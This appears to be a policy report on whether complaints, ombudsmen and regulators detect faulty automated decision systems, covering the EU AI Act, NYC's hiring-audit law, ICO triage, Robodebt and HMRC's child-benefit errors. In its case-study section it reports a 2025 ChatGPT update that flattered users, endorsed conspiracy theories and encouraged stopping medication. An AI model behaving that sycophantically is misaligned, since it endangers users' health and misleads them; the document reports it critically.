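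Article 73 of the AI Act requires a stronger response but covers far fewer problems. Serious incidents under the article include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), developers should report only breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit score that excludes people with names from a certain region. The Commission wanted to keep authorities from receiving many reports that needed no action.

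That is a reasonable aim, but one rejected candidate cannot show that a fault is large-scale. The pattern emerges only when someone puts many complaints together, and Article 73 does not require anyone to do so. A developer that never analyses complaints may therefore never become aware of the incident it would have to report. The draft guidance describes the reports as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns, but the developer must already have found the pattern to report it.

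When a developer reports a breach of fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Under the amended EU AI Act, developers supervised by the Commission's AI Office report to that office instead, and it passes the information to the authority in the developer's country. These reports could give an equality body a lead that no single complainant could supply.

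Article 73 already applies, but it will have little effect on recruitment software until the postponed high-risk rules apply too. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the article by August 2025. It published a draft that September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives 7 November as the deadline for comments.

### Complaints about a Dutch welfare tool

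A study of one Dutch city suggests that complaints can easily fail to reach the people who could fix a fault. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined the city's public register of algorithms, which listed 18 systems in use, and concentrated on Avola, a tool that applies the rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers whether someone qualifies. The eight participants came from the city's staff, the municipal ombudsman and two civil society groups. The researchers interviewed staff and asked participants to map who controlled the system and who received information about it.

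City staff said that a complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker handling the case. The register did not make clear what happened next. According to the city's own assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, Avola sent incident reports to its developer, but a participant from a civil society group could not tell whether these described people's cases or were just technical logs. The assessment also recorded that nobody tracked error rates. When asked how the city measured errors, staff had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

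de Troya and colleagues concluded that the city might be handling complaints one by one and never analysing them together. If so, nobody would ask the developer for a correction. This is a risk that they inferred from gaps in the documents, and they did not find a faulty decision or a breach of anyone's rights. The study covers one tool in one city. Still, Avola applies fixed rules, so a mistake in one rule would affect every claimant it covers, and a caseworker looking at a single file might see nothing unusual.

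Avola also had many of the safeguards that reformers ask for, including a public register entry, a rights assessment, a human decision-maker and a complaints procedure. Adding the missing link might cost little, since the city could log the rule behind each disputed decision and send the totals to the developer every month.

### Who complains, and who pretends to

Uneven reporting can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. If software harms a group twice as often as average, but its members make half the average number of reports per harm, their share of the complaints will equal their base share, and the test will probably never flag them. People who are used to unfair treatment, or afraid of the organisation concerned, may well be missed in this way.

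An administrator can reduce the problem by investigating a random sample of decisions, including some that nobody complained about, to estimate *b* for each group instead of guessing it. But sampling costs money, and a regulator that can afford large random samples may not need the complaints to find the fault. The samples would have to be small and serve mainly to check the test.

People can also distort the count with false complaints. Suppose 1,000 genuine complaints match the base shares exactly, with 200 from the group whose base share is 20%. In the hiring example, about 256 false complaints in that group's name would trigger an alarm. A deployer could also use false complaints to prevent an alarm. If older applicants really made 40% of the complaints, one false complaint in another group's name for every three genuine complaints would cut their share to 30%, which would probably keep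 the alarm from ever being triggered. Requiring an application number with each complaint would stop most of this, as long as the deployer could not invent the numbers.

Complaints written with AI are already common. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the FCA in February that, based on a small early sample, AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. Some complaints cited laws or past decisions that did not exist. Professional representatives had sent submissions of about 200 pages in response to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. In some types of case, heavy use of AI had also made the parties more entrenched, so more cases went to an ombudsman for a final decision.

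These problems matter less for the statistical test, which counts complaints by group and ignores how well people wrote them. They matter more if the administrator uses software to sort complaints by theme, because thousands of people using the same chatbot may describe different problems in the same words. AI could also improve the data by adding complaints that might otherwise be missing, since the Financial Ombudsman Service accepts that it helps people who are vulnerable, struggle with writing or face a language barrier.

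The ombudsman currently has very few complaints about AI to analyse, although about three-quarters of UK financial firms use it. A bank's customers may not know that a model was involved, so they complain about the refusal without mentioning the software. To link complaints to faulty systems, the ombudsman would have to ask the bank which system it had used and record the answer, even when that made no difference to the individual case.

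### Confidential settlements

Settling a complaint privately may also keep it out of the regulator's evidence. Suppose 100 people complain to an employer about a screening tool, and 40 of them are applicants over 50. The employer settles confidentially with 20 of those 40 before they approach the regulator. The regulator then receives 80 complaints, 20 of them (25%) from applicants over 50. That is below the 30% the test requires, and more complaints in the same proportions would not raise the share.

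The employer need not intend this. It may settle the strongest cases first, as most organisations would. An ombudsman's case fees would add to the incentive to settle. Banning settlements would be a poor solution, since people often want the money and an end to the dispute. A better solution would be to require the employer to log each complaint with the regulator when it arrives, before any negotiation, and to prevent confidentiality clauses from removing it from the log.

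### What the complainant gets

People who complain usually want the decision about them corrected, and the test does not help with that. In the hiring example, about 485 more people would have to complain after the first before the test raised an alarm. Even then, the alarm would show only that the tool probably treated a group worse, not whether it had misjudged the first applicant who complained.

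An underfunded regulator could easily treat collecting complaints as a substitute for resolving them. The ICO already records some complaints for information only. That is defensible if someone analyses the records and acts on them, but a person with a serious problem still deserves an answer. Staff at the municipal ombudsman in the Dutch study were wary of the systems perspective, and one told de Troya and colleagues that "our work is more about the human interest".

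Resolving individual complaints and detecting faulty systems do not have to compete, because they need much of the same information. An ombudsman who asks an employer why its software rejected an applicant will learn which tool and version it used, and can pass that on to a regulator for analysis. A regulator investigating a warning raised by complaints could in turn help individuals by obtaining and publishing pass rates like those the *Essop* claimants relied on.

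A regulator that confirmed a fault could also reopen the complaints that had led to it, and contact people who had never complained.

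## Whether affected people notice, complain and persist

The statistical test in the hiring example needed about 490 complaints. Each would have to come from someone who suspected the software was wrong and made the effort to complain to the right body. Ombudsmen, tribunals and courts also depend on people bringing cases to them.

### Noticing

Most people know about some uses of AI but not others. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 UK adults in late 2024. More than nine in ten had heard of driverless cars, but fewer than one in five had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults in 2022, and 30% correctly identified the use of AI in all six everyday examples, such as product recommendations and spam filters.

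Both surveys asked about AI in general. To learn how many people know that software decided something about them, researchers would have to compare each person's answer with the employer's or landlord's records, because someone who answers "no" may be right, or the employer or landlord may never have told them.

New York City's Local Law 144 allows a more direct check because it requires employers to publish bias audits and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents, as a job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

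These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, so an employer that has posted nothing might not use such a tool, might believe its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring its duty. The investigators could not tell which, and candidates can't either.

The problem lasted beyond the law's first year. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. According to his newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their tools or post audits, and applicants often did not know that a tool was screening them.

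The timing probably matters too. New York requires notice before the employer uses the tool, when nothing has gone wrong yet. The explanation that Colorado will require after a rejection seems more likely to make someone question the decision.

### Complaining

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received two complaints about automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, the period covered by a State Comptroller's audit, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

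One reason the department received so few complaints was that the city's telephone helpline, 311, often misrouted them. When the auditors called it with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% did not reach the department, a figure N'dure also cites. But misrouting cannot explain most of the shortage. If real callers fared no better than the auditors, the two complaints received would mean about eight were attempted, in a city of more than eight million people. Two complaints are too few for a reliable estimate, but even several times eight would be very few. Most candidates with grounds to complain probably did not know they had any.

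The New York City department that enforces Local Law 144 relied mainly on complaints to decide whom to investigate, so breaches went undiscovered when job candidates did not complain. When it did review 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. No court has ruled on these cases, and they concern missing audits and notices rather than discrimination. The 32 companies also cannot be taken to represent every employer in the city. Still, the comparison suggests that an agency can miss most breaches even at the companies it chooses to review.

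According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. The department committed to most of their 13 recommendations. DLA Piper expected the criticism to lead to stricter enforcement.

### Appealing against a health insurer

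Most American patients refused treatment by a Medicare Advantage insurer do not appeal, although they are much better placed to challenge a decision than rejected job applicants are. They know about the refusal, they receive instructions for appealing, and a doctor has usually said that they need the treatment.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed these insurers' reports to the government on prior authorisation (approval before treatment). In 2023 the insurers refused about 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures for 2024 were very similar. Both years' figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

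In 2023, about 306,000 of roughly 374,000 appeals led to a reversal, but this does not mean that insurers get four refusals in five wrong. Patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal when the case is strong. More than 2.8 million other refusals were never reconsidered. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the refusals without an appeal were right, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong. Appeals data cannot show where in this range the true rate lies.

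Not every reversal corrects a mistake. If a doctor sends a missing test result with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the original request and to approve the appeal.

A random sample of refusals avoids the bias that comes from counting only those people chose to appeal. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Medical reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample is small and older than KFF's data, and the reviewers applied a different test from an insurer reconsidering its own decision. But 13% is a much better estimate of the error rate than 82%, and if that rate held for 2023, insurers would still have wrongly refused more than 400,000 requests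 that year.

The 82% figure is useful to someone deciding whether to appeal, but it is weak evidence about the people who didn't. The same is true of the success rates at the Financial Ombudsman Service and the EU's dispute bodies for platforms.

### How the ICO sorts complaints

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, receives far more complaints than it can investigate. Its *Performance overview* records 76,743 in 2025/26, up from 42,315 the year before. In August 2025 the ICO had forecast 45,000 to 55,000. The total does not show how many concerned automated decisions, and the rise may reflect more harm, more awareness or easier ways to write a complaint.

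The ICO answered 27.4% of complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80% reported by Local Government Lawyer. *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues) reports that the share answered within six months fell from 98.4% to 69.5%. In August 2026 the regulator said it had not received the resources it needed for "unprecedented" demand (Civil Service World, *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds*, 2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026) and inherited the backlog.

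ICO staff used to take cases generally in date order. The ICO (2025) admitted in its consultation on reform that it had no dedicated triage team and no consistent criteria for identifying urgent cases, so a serious complaint could wait behind trivial ones. Under the framework it introduced in February 2026, staff first consider how much harm the problem caused, how many people it affected, whether those people need extra support, and whether the subject is one of the regulator's priorities. They may record lower-priority complaints "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation.

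The ICO grades harm as low, moderate or high, and its examples, which Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026) reproduces, show how a rejected job applicant might fare:

- **Low:** an employer answers a request for personal data two days late and leaves out a document, then apologises and supplies it.
- **Moderate:** an organisation wrongly tells a potential employer that someone has a criminal conviction, and corrects the mistake within a month.
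- **High:** a school emails a child's medical details to all parents.

The ICO adds that the false conviction could count as high harm if it stopped the person from getting a job. An applicant whose CV the software misread would therefore want to show that the mistake lost him the job, but he usually cannot. He has a better chance if the ICO treats recruitment software as a priority, as its recent audits suggest it does. He also has to describe the harm well, because staff grade it from what he writes. The ICO may do no more than record a complaint that lacks the information it needs.

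The consultation gave the example of reviewing an organisation after six complaints in two months. The ICO's eventual threshold of 12 in a month is four times that rate. When an organisation reaches the threshold, the ICO does not reopen complaints it has already closed and recorded. The first person to report a fault may therefore help the regulator notice it but get nothing in return.

Eighty-one people and organisations responded to the ICO's consultation. Some feared that the ICO would miss serious complaints, and twelve argued that failing to investigate could lead more organisations to break the law. The ICO replied that concentrating on the worst cases would give organisations a stronger incentive to comply. It also conceded in *The overall approach* that it could not guarantee a detailed investigation of every case and might have to put even some high-harm cases in a queue.

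### The threatened legal action

In June 2026 the Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group published their challenge to the framework. In the letter before action, Mishcon de Reya, writing for the Open Rights Group's director, James Killock, accepts that the ICO may decide how far to investigate a complaint but argues that it may not decline to investigate at all. In a 2023 case brought by Ben Delo, the Court of Appeal held that the ICO need not rule on every complaint but can give a view on whether a breach was likely. According to the letter, the ICO cannot form such a view if it files a complaint away because the harm seems small.

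Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO replied that its initial sorting counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. The group said it would watch how the ICO handled cases over the following months and sue if it kept using the framework to ignore valid complaints. It does not seem to have sued yet. MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026) reports that the ICO published an updated framework on 28 July, which fixed the review threshold and kept the power to record complaints without further enquiries.

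The ICO probably has the stronger legal position overall. Delo gave it broad discretion, and the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court refuses to hear appeal over responsibilities of Information Commissioner*). The campaigners also overstate their case when they say that the ICO shelves every complaint of low or moderate harm, since such a complaint can still get closer scrutiny under the other criteria. Their argument is more persuasive where staff grade a complaint on harm alone, without asking whether the organisation probably broke the law.

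Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* says that the regulator took "regulatory action" on one of 25,582 complaints in 2024. The ICO's own complaint totals are much higher, so the report must count on a different basis, and its figure leaves out cases resolved by a phone call or letter. Formal penalties are still rare. The ICO issued eight fines under the UK GDPR in 2025/26, worth £32.4 million in total, and the six that Bishop and colleagues describe concerned data security or children's data. According to Killock's letter, the ICO's impact assessment does not estimate how many people get no investigation, so complainants cannot find out.

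### Who is missing

Some people complain more readily than others about the same harm. This is hard to measure because researchers need to know about harm that nobody reported.

*Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) estimates how readily people in different parts of New York report hazards such as fallen trees to the city. A low number of reports could mean either few hazards or few complaints, so the researchers measured how quickly other people reported a hazard after the first report had shown that it existed. Across more than 100,000 reports, reporting rates differed substantially between neighbourhoods, even for similar hazards, and the differences were associated with social and economic conditions.

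In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), FTC economist Devesh Raval used the records of companies that the agency had taken to court to compare where their victims lived with where the complaints came from. People in areas with large ethnic minority populations complained less often relative to how often they were victims.

Neither study concerned automated decisions. Anyone walking past can see a fallen tree, and people often realise they have lost money to fraud. When software screens applicants, even well-educated ones may be almost as unlikely as anyone else to suspect a fault. The gap between groups could therefore be smaller, even though far fewer people complain. It could also be larger, if the few who do complain are those with a lawyer in the family.

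The ICO's new system could widen any gap. Seven respondents to its consultation were worried about people with disabilities, older people and people who face a language barrier. According to the ICO's *Impact of our proposed approach*, these people may struggle to describe the harm they suffered, and the ICO may then not consider their complaints further.

Public campaigns against AI systems are better documented, but they provide even less evidence about people who stay silent. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of an organisation, so by design the study covers only people who noticed and complained. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition" and added cases from academic studies and the news. From 87 candidates, they chose 43 well-documented, high-impact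 cases, leaving out general online grumbling.

In the study, public interest groups tended to act for those affected where harm was spread thinly or hard to trace. Individuals usually brought a challenge when they had suffered an obvious loss. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020. Everyone knew an algorithm had been used, the results arrived on one day, and students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions. Rejected job applicants usually lack these advantages.

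Organisations often responded to complaints by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, withholding information or offering small concessions, and many disputes went through several rounds. Pi and colleagues found that success was often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an organisation has promised to change, which someone seeking £100 and an explanation will rarely have time to do.

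### What silence would mean for the five views

If ministers rely on existing law, they could not treat a shortage of complaints as evidence that the law works. New York received two complaints in two years, although auditors readily found likely breaches. The government would have to pay for inspections that do not begin with a complaint. The ICO's review of 37 employers was a start, but it examined their processes. Inspectors would also need to check a random sample of rejections to see how many were wrong.

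An ombudsman would need the power to open cases on its own initiative and to apply a finding to everyone affected by the same fault. Employers would have to mention the ombudsman in the rejection message. Case fees would bring in little money and put little pressure on employers, so most of the funding would have to come from a levy. Prior approval by an AI regulator depends much less on complaints, though the regulator would still have to monitor systems after approving them.

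When harmed people do not sue, civil liability gives less incentive to be careful. If one harmed applicant in ten sues and recovers only their own loss, the employer pays for a tenth of the harm. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the loss, but damages in the UK and the EU are mostly meant to compensate the claimant. Fixed sums for each person, such as those in the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, come closer to restoring it, provided a claim can include people who have not signed up. *Lloyd v Google* makes such claims very difficult in the UK.

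Consumer regulators can already act for people who never noticed anything, as the FTC did for Rite Aid's shoppers. They would mainly have to find cases differently, by relying more on test applications, whistleblowers and demands for documents. Their orders should also require a company to use its own records to identify the people it harmed, because most customers won't receive a refund they have to claim.

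Using complaints to detect faults would need to change most, because a regulator that relies on them can miss harm to a group that seldom complains. The regulator would have to make random samples its main source of evidence and use complaints to decide which systems to sample first. It could also collect signals from people who would never write to it, such as job applicants who ask an employer to correct their data or who apply again with a reformatted CV.

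## Whether complaints have exposed faulty systems

Complaints have helped to expose several faulty systems, but the bodies set up to hear them have seldom got those systems changed. The table compares five episodes in which one system affected many people, four involving public bodies and one involving ChatGPT.

| Episode | Fault | First complaints | Time until the system changed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
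| ChatGPT update, 2025 | The chatbot flattered users and endorsed dangerous ideas | Users posted on social media | About a week | OpenAI restored the previous version |
| UK child benefit, 2025 | Incomplete travel data suggested that families had emigrated | Parents phoned the tax authority, HMRC | Two to four weeks after problems emerged | HMRC restored payments and compensated 51 people |
| Australian aged-care assessments, since 2025 | Assessors cannot replace a result they think is wrong | Older people and their families asked the health department for reviews | No override after 13 months | Individual reviews |
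| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | The welfare agency calculated debts from averaged income | Recipients contacted the agency, MPs and the Commonwealth Ombudsman | About three years | Refunds, cancelled debts and a class action |
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2014 | The tax authority demanded full repayment over small errors | Parents objected to the authority, then went to the National Ombudsman | About five years | At least €30,000 for each affected parent |

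### Corrections within a month

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and, as Dai and colleagues recount, encouraging people to stop taking their medication. About a week later OpenAI restored the previous version. No regulator was involved, and users had no formal complaints procedure.

In its own review, published that May, OpenAI said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had helped make the model too agreeable, which was the fault that users' complaints had exposed. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good.

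The fault spread on social media because almost anyone could reproduce it and the screenshots were funny or alarming. Dai and colleagues point out that a failure affecting only a small group would not spread this way. Withdrawing the update did not help anyone who had already followed its advice.

In the UK, HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and people who move abroad can lose it. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office matched airline data with HMRC's records to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains how the full launch in August 2025 went wrong.

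During the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records first and dropped anyone still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC could not get those staff in time for the launch and used temporary workers instead. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC then stopped people's payments immediately and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. Most of these people probably received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

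Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC described to Parliament errors involving untaken flights and Irish border crossings. The travel data also missed people who came home by ferry or train. The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* describes a woman who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Another woman, Tina Pearson, had no passport and had never been to Spain, where HMRC thought she lived. She thought the letter was a scam until her payments stopped.

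Parents' phone calls gave the earliest warning. HMRC handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week starting 15 September and 1,131 two weeks later. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), HMRC discovered the problem in mid-October. Yet in the week starting 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped at the end of the month. By then, MPs had raised cases and The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, had published an investigation with the Guardian. These pressures came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered most.

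HMRC's complaint figures for child benefit did not rise. They covered every kind of child benefit case, so complaints from a few thousand parents could easily have gone unnoticed in the total. Even so, a regulator watching only formal complaints would have missed the fault.

The 63% figure that Stephenson gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 matches HMRC's count from 30 November, when it had confirmed 14,994 of the 23,794 claimants as eligible. The National Audit Office reported that by April 2026, 59% were eligible and 38% were not. The eligible share presumably fell because HMRC had reopened or reclassified some cases. The travel data therefore identified many people whom HMRC should not have been paying, and the worst mistake was to stop everyone's money before checking.

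HMRC restored and backdated eligible families' payments, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. It offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, or about £63 each.

HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, had suspended each payment. If so, the data protection rules on solely automated decisions would not have helped these parents, even though software had picked them out. Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group asked why the ICO had not opened a formal investigation. The ICO told The Detail that it was in contact with HMRC and considering the information.

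### Two ombudsman reports from 2017

Robodebt was the nickname of a debt recovery scheme run by Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink. Software compared the income people reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, Centrelink spread the yearly income evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gave her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income, so she appeared to owe money.

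After complaints surged around the end of 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme. His April 2017 report criticised how Centrelink treated people and recommended improvements, but it accepted that the debts were accurate given the information Centrelink had. It did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that it was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office about the legal position.

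Some recipients had already won their cases by then. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The tribunal was free to use and could reverse decisions, and it had found the scheme's central fault within months. But the government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so almost nobody else learned of the ruling, and it cleared one person's debt without stopping the scheme.

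The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for a recipient, Deanna Amato. It refunded about A$750 million. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after lawyers relied on evidence the Royal Commission uncovered.

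The Dutch National Ombudsman correctly identified an injustice in 2017 but could not end it. In 2014, the tax authority had stopped childcare benefits for families who used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud. As the authority interpreted the law, parents who could not account for a small part of their costs had to repay the whole benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The ombudsman's report, *No Power Play but Fair Play*, examined the treatment of 232 families, found it disproportionate and recommended an apology and compensation.

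The families had to wait until the end of 2019 for compensation. In the meantime, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed the authority for documents. One document, a memo by the authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, became public only in 2020. In March 2017, five months before the ombudsman did, she had recommended compensating the parents. The country's highest administrative court also upheld the strict repayment rule for years, until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice.

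The parents' complaints exposed the harsh rule but not the model that the tax authority had used since 2013 to score benefit applications for risk and select some for checks. Parents could not see their scores. The Dutch data protection authority investigated the tax authority's use of nationality data and found in July 2020 that using it in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

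On 1 November 2025 Australia began using the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care the government would fund for each older person. An assessor records the person's health and circumstances, and a rules-based algorithm turns the answers into a funding level that the assessor cannot change. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance promised assessors an override, but that the government removed it before the launch. Emails released by the Department of Health and Aged Care (2026) show officials still circulating "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025.

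Liao reports 989 requests for review by about June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. The department had finalised 606 of them. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those 224. Another 215 people had withdrawn, and 102 had no legal right to a review. As with appeals against health insurers, the 59% rate does not show how often the tool is wrong about people who did not request a review.

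In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into complaints about an aged care tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports criticism that he was examining the complaints and not the algorithm.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the ombudsman, in a report published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions and the other on setting up a body to audit them.

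The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 trials of the assessment questions in 2023, but the ombudsman replied that those trials used earlier versions of the tool. The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

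The ombudsman recommended a law letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Liao explains that assessors using this process can change the tool's inputs but not its result. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review, due in the first half of that year.

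Aged Care Insite reports that a bill to restore the override passed the Senate, but that the Labor government moved to shut down debate on it. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law.

### Why some corrections came sooner

People notice a fault more easily when the harm is visible. A parent knows when child benefit stops, but a Robodebt recipient often had to work out what they had earned years earlier to tell whether a debt was real. Even within the aged-care system, the government acted sooner for people whose problem was easiest to recognise. In June 2026 it announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to reflect how fast they were deteriorating.

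But visibility does not explain everything, because Robodebt was national news within months. How much the organisation would lose by fixing the fault seems to matter more. OpenAI could return to a previous version. HMRC restored the payroll check and still expects its long-term savings, originally estimated at £366 million over five years, to be broadly unchanged. Ending averaging, by contrast, meant giving up the method behind most of Robodebt's debts and refunding what people had paid. An override in aged care could also raise spending, and the department has stressed that funding is limited. These cases suggest, though there are only a handful, that complaints work best when the organisation can fix the fault without abandoning the purpose of the system.

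When an organisation resists, someone has to be able to force it to disclose what it knows. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had legal powers to demand information in 2017, but officials still misled his office. The Royal Commission questioned them in public. In Britain, auditors found that the Home Office match had covered five years of travel instead of the pilot's 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the launch. In each of these inquiries, the facts came out after the system had changed, so they did more to explain the fault and, in Australia, to increase the compensation than to stop the harm.

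All four public-sector systems were within an ombudsman's remit. The Dutch and Australian ombudsmen could only recommend changes. In the UK, claimants normally had to finish HMRC's complaints process before going to the independent Adjudicator, which would have taken longer than the correction did.

### Faults that never became scandals

These episodes are a poor guide to how often complaints expose faults, because they include only faults that someone found. They also overrepresent public bodies, which have to answer to MPs, auditors and inquiries. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) describes one such inquiry, for which senior HMRC officials were to give evidence. No parliamentary committee routinely questions employers about the applicants their software rejected.

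HMRC's pilot suspended payments to 3,656 people in 2024, and 61% of its enquiries found that the claimant was not eligible. If the same rate applied to everyone suspended, roughly 1,400 eligible people lost their payments until they could prove they were eligible. HMRC treated the pilot as a success, and a government board approved the wider launch. There was no public outcry until the following year, when HMRC suspended payments to more than six times as many people.
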